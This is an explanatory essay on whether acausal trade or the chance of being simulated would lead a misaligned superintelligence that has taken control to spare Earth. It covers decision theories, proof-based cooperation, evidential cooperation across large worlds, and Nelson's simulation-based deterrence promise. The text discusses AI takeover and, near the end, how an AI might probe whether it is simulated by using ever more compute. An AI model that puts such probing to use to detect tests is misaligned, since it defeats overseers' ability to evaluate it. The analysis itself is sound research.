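# Would acausal trade or the chance of being simulated lead a superintelligence to spare Earth?

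## The question and the decision theory it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. AI safety researchers worry about a misaligned one, whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity want, and they have argued for years about what it would do with people after taking control. The pessimistic answer is that it would kill them because it has other uses for the planet. Some writers argue that even an AI with no concern for people might leave the Earth alone, purely out of self-interest.

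The stock example of a misaligned AI is the paperclip maximiser, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose one controls the solar system. The Earth is a tiny part of the matter it can eventually have, so it would give up very little by sparing the planet. But the Earth would still make a great many paperclips, and no human can reward the AI for sparing it or punish the AI for destroying it. If those are the only considerations, the AI will turn the Earth into paperclips. The question is whether anyone else could give it a reason not to.

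Two candidates keep coming up, and Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, dates the earliest mention he knows of to a message-board post that Rolf Nelson wrote in 2007. One is acausal trade, an exchange between agents who cannot affect or contact each other, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. Somewhere beyond the AI's reach there may be agents who would like the Earth to survive and who would make some paperclips in return. The other candidate is the chance that the AI's world is not what it seems. Perhaps it is running inside a simulation, and whoever built the simulation is watching how it treats the humans in it and will reward restraint. (An AI might also spare people because it cares about them a little, or because they have something to trade with it in the ordinary way, but those are separate reasons.)

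An AI that considers only the effects of its acts can take into account a simulator who might reward it, because the reward would be one of those effects. Acausal trade requires an AI that lets its choice depend on things the choice does not cause. Whether a rational agent ever does that is one of the oldest open disputes in decision theory.

### Expected utility and linear values

Both sides of that dispute start from expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number representing how much an agent values it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

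Utility need not be proportional to quantity. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) compares a sure $1 million with a 50% chance of $3 million. The gamble has the higher average payout, $1.5 million. But someone with no money might assign a utility of 1,000 to $1 million and only 1,500 to $3 million. The gamble's expected utility is then 750, so she takes the sure million. Economists call this diminishing returns, meaning that each additional dollar is worth less to her than the one before.

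A paperclip maximiser has linear values, meaning that each further unit of resources is worth as much to it as the last. It prefers a 50% chance of three galaxies to one galaxy for certain, because the gamble yields 1.5 galaxies on average. An agent with diminishing returns loses little by giving up one planet among many, but a linear agent loses as much as if the planet were its only one. It therefore spares the Earth only if it expects to get at least as many paperclips in return as the Earth would provide. That compensation can be unlikely if it is large enough. If the Earth is worth 1 unit to the AI, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 2,000 units is worth 2, so a linear agent spares the Earth to get it.

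### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard test case for choices that are correlated with things they do not cause. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a good record has already guessed her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. Nothing can change the contents now.

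| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best effects. A CDT agent sees that taking both boxes, the bottom row of the table, pays $1,000 more in each column. Her choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, so she takes both. Nozick imagined a friend standing behind the boxes who can see into the opaque one. Whatever the friend sees, he would tell her to take both if he were allowed to speak.

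Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Learning that one had taken only one box would be excellent news, because the predictor probably foresaw that choice and put the million in the box.

How good does the predictor have to be? Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets the derivation out. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, the same whichever choice the agent makes, and let a dollar be worth one unit of utility. Then:

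- Taking one box is worth R × 1,000,000.
- Taking both is worth (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Taking one box is better when R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Collecting the terms in R gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, and so R > 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin flip is therefore enough, provided that the agent treats her choice as linked to the prediction. At 90% accuracy, one box is worth $900,000 on average and two boxes are worth $101,000. At exactly 50% there is no link, so the million is equally likely to be there whatever she does, and she gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

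The threshold is ½ + K/(2M), where M is the large prize and K is the small one. If the large prize is only ten times the small one, the predictor needs to be right more than 55% of the time.

R has to be the agent's own probability, given her choice and everything else she knows. Neal illustrates this with a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which a philosophy graduate student learns that the predictor asked only about her field of study. She knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Her decision then gives her no further evidence about the box, and even an EDT agent in her place would take both. An AI that can already see that it has won, and that humans have nothing left, may be in a similar position. This is why some versions of acausal trade require an updateless agent, which follows the policy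 that looked best before it learned which world it was in. Such an agent would leave the $1,000 even if both boxes were transparent and it could see the million.

### Logical decision theory

A third family of views, logical decision theory (LDT), includes updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Newcomb's Problem*, an LDT agent decides as though it were choosing the logical output of its own decision algorithm. In practice, it chooses as if it set the output of every copy or prediction of its reasoning at once.

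*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly they give the same answer to the same sum, and nobody can coherently imagine their answers differing. A good predictor contains something like a second calculator that computes the agent's decision. An LDT agent who imagines taking both boxes therefore also imagines that the predictor foresaw it, so she takes only one.

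That is EDT's answer, but the two views disagree in the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smoking is correlated with lung cancer only because a lesion causes both, so giving up smoking protects nobody. A CDT agent who enjoys smoking smokes. An EDT agent, on the usual reading, abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. (Some defenders of EDT reply that she can feel the craving before she decides, so she already has that evidence and may as well smoke.) An LDT agent smokes, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, does not run a model of her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by asking which commitments a CDT agent would make in advance. She would commit to taking one box if the commitment took effect before the prediction, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, so the two cases differ even by her own standards.

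An agent's decision theory determines who can be its partner in acausal trade. Evidential decision theory (EDT) lets the agent count any correlation between its choice and a stranger's. Logical decision theory (LDT) counts the correlation only if the stranger runs the agent's reasoning, or reasoning similar enough to predict its result.

Defenders of CDT grant that one-boxers leave richer, but reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that a bad rule can always prosper if somebody pays people for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a rule of picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet, which would do very well under a predictor who rewarded it. They then argue that Newcomb's predictor is different, because it pays for the predicted act regardless of how the agent arrived at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes that a CDT agent can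 agree that it is rational, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, while insisting that the act itself remains irrational. So CDT looks right if one is evaluating the act, given that the boxes are already full or empty, but the case for one-boxing is hard to resist if one is evaluating what kind of agent to be.

Even CDT recommends taking one box in some versions of Newcomb's problem. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If a mind is a matter of what a brain computes, the simulated participant would be conscious and unable to tell her experience from the real one's, so the participant can't know whether she is real or simulated. Suppose she considers both equally likely and cares how much the real participant takes home. If she is simulated, taking one box *causes* the predictor to supply the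 million; if she is real, it forfeits $1,000. The expected gain is $500,000 and the expected loss is $500, so a CDT agent takes one box. For the same reason, the possibility of being simulated could influence an AI that rejects acausal reasoning altogether.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Trade needs two agents making choices, but Newcomb's problem has only one. Yudkowsky and Soares give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against her psychological twin, someone who reasons exactly as she does. Both know they are twins. They sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each choose to cooperate or defect. The first figure in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is her twin's.

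| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 / $1,000,000 | $0 / $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 / $0 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

The agent's payoffs are the same four as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A CDT agent defects because defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperating is evidence that her twin will too. An LDT agent cooperates because the same reasoning determines both choices, and she prefers the outcome in which each gets $1 million.

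Two agents who are exact copies, then, can both benefit by doing each other a favour, even if they never communicate. An alien or future human civilisation that reasons only somewhat alike is very different from an exact copy, and not everyone accepts the argument even for exact copies. Neal, for example, thinks that ordinary prisoner's dilemmas resemble a different problem, in which the predictor makes one guess for the whole population, and that defecting is correct in such dilemmas.

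### Where the theories stand

CDT has wide support among philosophers. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, 39% of the 1,071 respondents with a view on Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards one, and 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Support for two boxes was stronger among the 48 decision theorists, at 73% against 21% for one box, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on the same data. The commentator calls these specialists "astonishingly wrong" and wonders why academic decision theorists disagree so sharply with those on LessWrong, a forum where many AI alignment researchers write.

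LDT is followed mainly by those researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment. The survey question cannot measure support for LDT, since a one-boxer may hold EDT, LDT or neither. A majority among 48 specialists also does not show what an AI would do, because that depends on how the AI reasons, not on which theory is correct.

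Neal, who favours taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem that could be staged with present technology, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) partly blames writers who claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. The paper also proposes another theory.

### Branches, measure and the reachable universe

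Trade with agents one can never meet also requires that they exist, or at least that they might. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, history keeps dividing into branches. In some branches humanity may build an AI that shares its goals, and in others a paperclip maximiser. Only 19% of the philosophers who answered that question in the PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards many-worlds, but distant regions of a very large universe could also contain such agents. To add up outcomes across these places, an agent needs a measure, the weight it gives to each branch, world or copy. The resources at stake in each are those of the reachable universe, the matter that a civilisation starting from Earth could get to before cosmic expansion or other civilisations stopped it. Suppose that paperclip maximisers win in branches with a total measure of 0.8 and humans win in the remaining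 0.2, with equally large reachable universes in all of them. If every maximiser gives up 1% of its universe, the average across all branches is 0.8 × 1%, or 0.8% of a universe. To match that in full, the humans who won would have to use 4% of theirs for paperclips, since 0.2 × 4% is also 0.8%.

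## Cooperation between agents who never meet, 1983 to 2017

A paperclip maximiser and its exact copy both want paperclips, so they have nothing to trade. Acausal trade requires agents who reason alike but want different things. Several writers have tried to show that such agents could cooperate without any contact. They began with a game played by post among acquaintances, and by 2017 the proposed partners were civilisations in parts of the universe that no signal from Earth will ever reach.

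### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, described a prisoner's dilemma he had run by letter with twenty friends and colleagues. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, retells it with simpler payoffs. Each player answers C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting the others. Answering C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen players, while answering D adds $5 to the player's own. Each player receives $38 (19 × $2) if everyone answers C, but only $5 if everyone answers D. Yet a player who switches from C to D gains $5 whatever the others do, so under standard game theory each player should answer D.

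Hofstadter hoped all twenty players would cooperate. He argued that if the players are all rational and the problem has one rational answer, they will all find it, just as schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 correctly all get 39. Then either all twenty cooperate or all twenty defect, and everyone prefers that all cooperate. He called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

Fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated. With Oesterheld's payoffs, each defector would have earned $17 and each cooperator $10. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the problem and then defected, because nothing he did would affect anybody else. Scott Buresh assumed that the others thought as he did. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he concluded that a third of the players would cooperate, and worked out that he should defect against such a group. One cooperator tossed a coin, and another didn't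 want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

A later experiment by Shafir and Tversky, which Oesterheld cites, fits Hofstadter's idea a little better. Players defected 97% of the time when they knew their opponent had defected, 84% when they knew she had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know her choice. One would expect this pattern if people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's, since that evidence is worthless once they know what the other player did. The usual explanation is that people are irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that most people have strong intuitions of this sort.

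Knowing what the others will do can leave everyone worse off. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' cards and reliably tells each player that nearly all the others will defect. Each player then defects too, and all of them end up poorer than if the postal worker had kept quiet.

### Drescher and Dai

Hofstadter worked from examples and never published a full theory, according to LessWrong's entry on superrationality. Gary Drescher took the idea further in his book *Good and Real* (2006), which Oesterheld calls the most extensive analysis he knows of. Drescher noticed that an agent who helps another can get help in return from a third.

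Oesterheld illustrates the point with a long line of people who don't know their places in it. Each can give $5 to the next person or take $2 for herself. Nobody can repay the person who gave to her. But if they all reason alike, a person who gives has evidence that the person before her gave too, so she expects to end up with $5 if she gives and $2 if she doesn't.

The cooperation fails if they know their places in line. No one can give to the first person, so she keeps her $2. The second person works this out and keeps hers, and so does everyone after her. An AI that has just taken over its part of the universe may well think of itself as first in line.

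Whether it would give anyway depends on whether it is updateless. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked the reader to imagine being an AI that has access to its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output Y. A later version of Dai's theory chooses a complete policy f, which assigns an output to every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy as

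EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

Here E ranges over the possible histories of the world, M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it follows f, and U(E) is how much it values E. When the agent receives X, it does what the best policy prescribes for X.

The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950. After tails, paying just loses $100. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that CDT and EDT agents would both see the value of agreeing beforehand but would refuse to pay after tails. An updateless agent would pay, and it would also give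 at the head of Oesterheld's line, provided that giving in every position looked like the best policy before it knew its own position.

A CDT agent can achieve some of this cooperation by committing to it in advance, as it would before the prediction in Newcomb's problem. The commitment covers copies made of it later, but gives it no reason to help agents whose reasoning doesn't derive from its own. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, though, near-copies of the agent constantly branch off, so Oesterheld thinks even a CDT agent has reason to accept a weaker form of his argument.

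### Proving that the other agent will cooperate

Superrationality relies on a rough judgement that two agents think alike. Computer programs could do better by reading each other's code. In the simplest arrangement, each program compares the other's text with its own, cooperates if they match and defects if they don't. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in his 2004 paper "Program Equilibrium", following related work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, since the other player's program would then defect. But the match has to be exact, so two programs that do the same thing but are written differently will defect against each other.

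Simulating the other program would be more flexible, but two programs that simulate each other will loop forever. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, Barasz, LaVictoire and colleagues found a way to avoid this, which they describe in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their programs search for proofs instead. The basic one, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

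Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this isn't obvious, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The argument goes as follows.

1. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Its opponent here is FairBot, so a proof of P would make P true. Anyone can verify this from the code, so the formal system proves "if P is provable, then P".
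2. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P". Logicians have a standard technique for constructing sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
3. Suppose that L is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of P, and by step 1 P is then true.
4. Step 3 shows that if L is provable, then P. That is the sentence L, so the system has now proved L.
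5. Since L really is provable, step 3 yields a proof of P with nothing left to suppose. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

Steps 2 to 5 make up Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic that if a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it proves P. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites the theorem to go straight from step 1 to the conclusion. FairBot still defects against a program that always defects, because a sound system contains no proof that such a program will cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extended the result to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

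These proofs show that conditional cooperation without communication is at least coherent, but they require each program to have the other's code. An AI can't obtain the code of an agent beyond the reach of any signal, and would have to guess from physics and evolution what sort of agents exist. Oesterheld takes this as a reason to return to superrationality, which requires only a belief that the other agent reasons similarly.

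### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little between people on Earth, because they can usually reward and punish each other, know a good deal about what others will do, and are few in number. He applies it to a universe so large that most of its inhabitants can never interact. Several theories in physics suggest that we live in such a universe. Space may be infinite, which the cosmologist Max Tegmark called the simplest and most popular model, or the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics may be correct. Under most value systems, an agent who gives these theories only a 50% chance should still act largely as if they were true, because its choice is linked to far more other choices if they are.

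Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can do 1 more unit of good by her own values, or she can create a society that produces art and science and do 100 units of good by the values of others. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world full of both art and suffering, and she could easily relieve the suffering. Each would prefer that they help each other. If they reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too. Neither needs to be able to check what the other does. Oesterheld writes in *Invitation to comment on a draft* that it is enough to know before deciding that the other reasons similarly, as with an exact copy.

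This is evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Oesterheld called multiverse-wide superrationality. It works only if the partners care about what happens in places they will never see, can find out roughly what the others value, and can provide it. There must also be something to gain, which requires a resource that is worth more to the other party than to its owner. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples, in separate universes, with a hundred tons of steel each. They should not trade, because each ton spent on the other's goal is a ton lost to one's own.

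### How strong the link must be

Let two agents, Ann and Bea, each be able to give up 1 unit by her own values to create 3 units by the other's. Let p be the probability that Bea gives if Ann gives, and q the probability that Bea gives if Ann doesn't. An EDT agent in Ann's position compares two sums:

- If she gives, she expects 3p − 1.
- If she keeps, she expects 3q.

Giving is better when 3d > 1, where d = p − q is the amount by which Ann's giving raises the probability that Bea gives. So d must exceed one third. If each is 80% likely to do what the other does, d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so Ann gives. At 60%, d is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so she doesn't. Oesterheld derives the general rule that the recipient's gain must exceed the giver's loss divided by d. For a CDT agent, the relevant d is zero because Ann's giving has no causal effect on Bea.

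The value of d might be tiny between a misaligned AI and an unknown civilisation. Oesterheld replies that the number of agents makes up for this. If 99.99% of agents have no link to one's choice but a billion others do, and cooperating raises each linked agent's chance of cooperating by one percentage point, then one should expect ten million more cooperators. He says this differs from gambling on a tiny chance of an enormous prize, because many nearly independent small chances add up to an almost certain result.

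However, Ann's choice is also evidence about distant agents who share *her* values, and their giving reduces what she cares about. Suppose she cares about totals across the universe, and that there are 1,000 agents with Bea's values and another 1,000 with her own. If her giving raises each agent's probability of giving by 0.01, she gains 3 × 1,000 × 0.01, or 30 units, and loses 1 + 1,000 × 0.01, or 11, so she gives even though d is far below one third. But if the agents with her own values are near-copies of her, and her giving raises their probability of giving by 0.5, she would lose 501 units, so she keeps what she has. Large numbers therefore help, but Ann gains from giving only if her link to agents with Bea's values is at least about a third as strong as her link to agents with her own.

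Whether it is that strong depends on whether people or machines with different goals tend to reason about cooperation in the same way. Oesterheld argues that they do, because a decision theory is a method for pursuing any goals. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik both reject CDT but have very different values. Oesterheld admits that nobody has an agreed method for working out how strongly two agents' decisions are linked, so the size of d is more or less a guess.

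He also considers whether some links might be negative, so that cooperating makes other agents defect. This may be true of a few eccentric agents, but it can't be the general pattern. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. Among many agents, the average link can be strongly positive but only very slightly negative.

### What the bargain would be

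Real partners would differ in what they own and in what they can do for each other, so they need some way of deciding who gets what. Oesterheld proposes that they all adopt one compromise utility function. He requires that if every partner likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the compromise is a weighted sum of the partners' utility functions:

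u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ.

Each agent maximises u* in its own region. If an agent favoured its own values even slightly, it would pass up chances to benefit others by a little more than it lost. Because the agents' decisions are linked, the others would do the same.

Choosing the weights is harder because an agent's preferences stay the same if its utilities are all multiplied by 100, so adding up raw utilities is meaningless. Oesterheld argues against rescaling every utility function to run from 0 to 1, though it looks fair, because a millionaire would then devote half her fortune to a beggar's wishes and get little back, so she would have no reason to join. He prefers weights that give every partner an equal gain from the deal, but leaves open how to calculate them.

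The weights also depend on when the partners settle them. Suppose two agents will each control a button on a distant cake machine. One values a strawberry cake at 2 units and a vanilla cake at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. Each can send herself 1 cake or the other agent 1.2 cakes. Neither knows yet which flavour the machine makes, and the two flavours are equally likely. If they agree to send all the cake to whoever prefers that flavour, one agent gets 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4 units to her, and the other gets nothing, so each expects 2.2 units. If each sent cake only to herself, each would expect 1.5. But if the machine turns out to make vanilla, the agent who prefers strawberry loses by keeping the deal, and she keeps it only if she is updateless or has bound herself to it.

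Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, later turned these questions into a formal bargaining problem in which the parties are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. He confirms that the partners must all maximise the same weighted sum to leave no gains unclaimed, but rejects choosing the weights by rescaling utilities. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains. For instance, a deal that gives two agents 4 units each (a product of 16) beats one that gives them 7 and 1 (a product of 7). The rule might serve as a focal point, an option that agents settle on because they expect others to do the same. Treutlein wrote part of the work with support from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published much of the early work on the subject but, according to its *Overview*, does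 not currently treat this research as a priority.

### Unknown values, infinite worlds and missing partners

Nobody knows what distant agents want, but Oesterheld argues that most of them probably evolved, or descend from creatures that evolved, so they are likely to care about some of the things social animals care about, such as the welfare of those who cooperate. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, in that a future without one of them, such as the dislike of endless repetition, could be almost worthless. If alien values are also fragile, a rough guess at them might benefit nobody. Oesterheld thinks a rough guess is more useful than this suggests, because a cooperator doesn't need to please any particular species. If values throughout the universe are spread fairly densely, a guess that misses one civilisation's values will be close to another's. He concedes that people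 today know too little to apply the idea to most practical questions, and recommends leaving the details to better-informed successors.

A different problem is that agents can't always compare actions by total value if there are infinitely many worlds. If the universe already contains infinitely many happy people, helping a million more doesn't change the total. The problem is worse if every possible world exists, because then everything happens somewhere no matter what anyone does, and Oesterheld notes that no action seems better than any other. An agent can avoid this by comparing averages weighted by some measure, but it has to choose the measure, and two agents with different measures may disagree about whether a trade benefits them both.

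Even in a finite universe, a potential trading partner may not exist. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a series of posts in 2017 that this uncertainty reduces acausal trade in two ways. There may be fewer partners to contribute, and those that do exist contribute less because they also doubt that others exist.

Suppose that two agents reason identically and that each thinks the other exists with probability r. A gift of size x adds 3x to the recipient's payoff and takes x²/2 from the giver's, so each extra unit takes more from the giver than the last. Each agent expects 3rx − x²/2, which is highest when x = 3r. If the other agent certainly exists, each gives 3 and receives a gift worth 9. If r is one half, each gives 1.5 and has a one-half chance of receiving a gift worth 4.5, for an average of 2.25, a quarter of what it receives when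 the other certainly exists. Treutlein also finds, in several simple cases, that the gains shrink as belief in the other agent falls. In the case of Ann and Bea, where each unit given takes the same amount from the giver, trade would stop altogether once r fell to one third, even if their choices were perfectly linked, because Ann would give only if 3rd > 1.

Armstrong also rejected the idea that agents should honour bargains they would have made before any of them existed. Such a bargain would insure each agent against never existing, and an agent that exists no longer needs the insurance. An updateless agent might disagree, for the same reason it pays after the coin lands tails.

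### How a cooperating AI would use its resources

If the argument works, a paperclip maximiser with the right decision theory would use some of its resources for other agents' values wherever the benefit to them was much larger than the loss in paperclips. It would expect other agents to make paperclips for the same reason. It would make a real effort, because pretending would be evidence that its partners were pretending too.

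A superintelligence would cooperate with agents whose choices are linked to its own. Oesterheld holds that a cooperator can safely exclude everyone who doesn't reason superrationally, because its superrational partners have nothing to fear from that exclusion. That probably excludes most people on Earth. He also expects a compromise to give each party weight in proportion to its power, which would leave people with very little weight after an AI had taken everything they owned. He wonders whether AIs that value paperclips might give extra weight to the values that held power originally, but calls this an intuition rather than an argument.

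One of Oesterheld's examples resembles Earth's case. The leader of an advanced civilisation discovers a primitive one, and her advisers recommend destroying it for its resources. Oesterheld thinks she should refuse if the two civilisations' decisions are closely enough linked, since she may herself be at the mercy of a stronger civilisation she hasn't met. But she loses this reason if others don't reason as she does, or if she is sure that she is the strongest and isn't updateless.

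Distant cooperators might also want the Earth to survive for its own sake. Oesterheld believes that nearly all value systems regard premature death and extinction as bad, which supports this possibility. But the AI would compare sparing the Earth with everything else it could do for those cooperators. If they would get 3 units of value from a surviving Earth and 5 from some other use of the same matter, an AI following the compromise would take the Earth apart.

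## Proposals to restrain an AI by the chance that it is simulated, 2003 to 2018

An AI that sees no point in doing favours for distant agents might still wonder whether somebody is running its world on a computer. Even an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would care whether a simulator was going to reward it or switch it off. How much this matters depends on how likely the AI thinks such a simulator is and on what reward the simulator would offer.

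### The simulation argument

Most writers on the subject start from an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. He considered advanced civilisations that might run "ancestor simulations", which reproduce a history like ours in enough detail that the people in them are conscious. Like Neal's argument about Newcomb's predictor, this assumes that a mind depends only on what a brain computes. Bostrom estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. A single civilisation could therefore create far more simulated people than had ever lived in its own past.

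Let f be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that survive to reach that level, and let N be the average number of ancestor simulations that each survivor runs. If a simulation contains about as many people as a real history, the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

fN / (fN + 1).

If one civilisation in 100 gets that far and the survivors run 1,000 simulations each, fN is 10, so ten out of every eleven such people live in simulations. With a million simulations each, the fraction rises to 99.99%. It stays low only if f or N is very small. Bostrom concluded that at least one of these claims is true:

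- Almost no civilisations at our stage reach technological maturity.
- Almost no mature civilisations run ancestor simulations.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The argument doesn't establish which, and Bostrom thought it sensible to spread one's confidence roughly evenly over the three.

Bostrom used an indifference principle to move from the last claim to what you should believe about your own case. If a fraction x of the people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no other evidence about whether you do, your credence that you do should be x. He compared this to learning that x% of the population carry a genetic sequence with no noticeable effects. Without a test, you should be x% confident that you carry it.

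### Nelson's promise

The philosopher Adam Elga showed in 2004 that reasoning of this kind could be used to coerce someone. In his story, Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base when he receives a message saying that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base. They will torture the duplicate if it tries to go ahead with the attack. Dr Evil can't tell which of the two he is. Elga concluded that a rational Dr Evil would surrender, though he was "not entirely comfortable" with this, as Nelson noted in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). Nelson guessed that Elga would not give in if he were in Dr Evil's place.

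Rolf Nelson had made a similar proposal about AI earlier that year, before coming across Elga's paper. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, calls Nelson's proposal the most explicit of the early attempts to influence a future AI by sending it a message. Nelson imagined two possible futures. In one, people build a friendly AI, one that shares their goals, in 2040. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI that wants to compute the result of some calculation C to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware.

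Nelson publicly promised that if the friendly AI came first, he would ask it in about 2050 to create a copy of the hypothetical rogue AI, with the goals, beliefs and observations the rogue AI would have had. He would run the copy until it thought it was about to decide humanity's fate. If it tried to destroy humanity, he would shut it down before it finished C. If it rewrote its own code to become friendly and calculated C harmlessly, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI in 2040 would have read the promise on the internet and couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy, so it might choose not to destroy humanity.

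He then added a more general promise, because the AIs would be better than him at working out what would deter them. In 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which promise he should have made in 2007, and act as though he had made it.

Nelson's proposal is closer to an offer than a threat, though he described it as deterrence. If he had promised nothing and the friendly AI had come first, no rogue AI would have existed in that future to calculate C. Shutting down the simulation therefore leaves the rogue AI's goal no worse off, while a copy that holds back gets something it would not otherwise have had.

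### When restraint pays

Let q be the AI's credence that it is in a simulation that rewards restraint. Let R be what it receives there for sparing people, and c what it gives up by sparing them if the world is real. If it spares nobody, it keeps c in the real world and gets nothing from the simulators.

| | World is a simulation that pays (probability q) | World is real (probability 1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
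| AI spares people | gains R | loses c |
| AI doesn't | gains nothing | loses nothing |

Restraint pays when

qR > (1 − q)c, or equivalently q > c / (R + c).

Matolcsi suggests that civilisations that solved alignment reward an AI with 10 planets for sparing one. With R = 10 and c = 1, the threshold chance of being simulated is 1/11, or about 9%. A reward of 100 planets lowers it to about 1%, and a reward of one planet raises it to 50%.

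The AI's credence that it is in some sort of simulation can be much higher than q. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is simulated, and that one simulation in ten rewards restraint, q is only 5%. The AI loses nothing by showing restraint in simulations that ignore its choice. Restraint therefore gives it a 5% chance of gaining 10 planets and a 50% chance of losing one, which is exactly the break-even point. But some simulators might reward conquest instead. In a comment on Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Michael Vassar objected that the AI might recognise some other type of simulation as more likely than the type in which friendliness is best. If simulations that reward conquest with 10 planets are as common as those that offer the same reward for restraint, the two cancel out and the AI takes the Earth.

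### Whether the AI could tell

The calculation requires that the AI be unable to tell a simulated situation from a real one. If it could find out that its world was real, q, the probability that it is simulated, would fall to zero and nobody could influence it this way.

Nelson passed on a suggestion from the writer gwern that an AI might find out whether it is simulated by deliberately using more and more computing power, on the theory that a simulation would eventually run short. The simulators would then have to punish the AI for probing or fake the results of its calculations. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a reason to think simulators would have enough computing power to run convincing simulations. An AI that has only just overtaken humanity uses a small part of one planet's resources, so simulating it takes far less computing power than simulating one that has spread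 across galaxies. A mature civilisation could simulate great numbers of these early AIs with a minute fraction of its computers.

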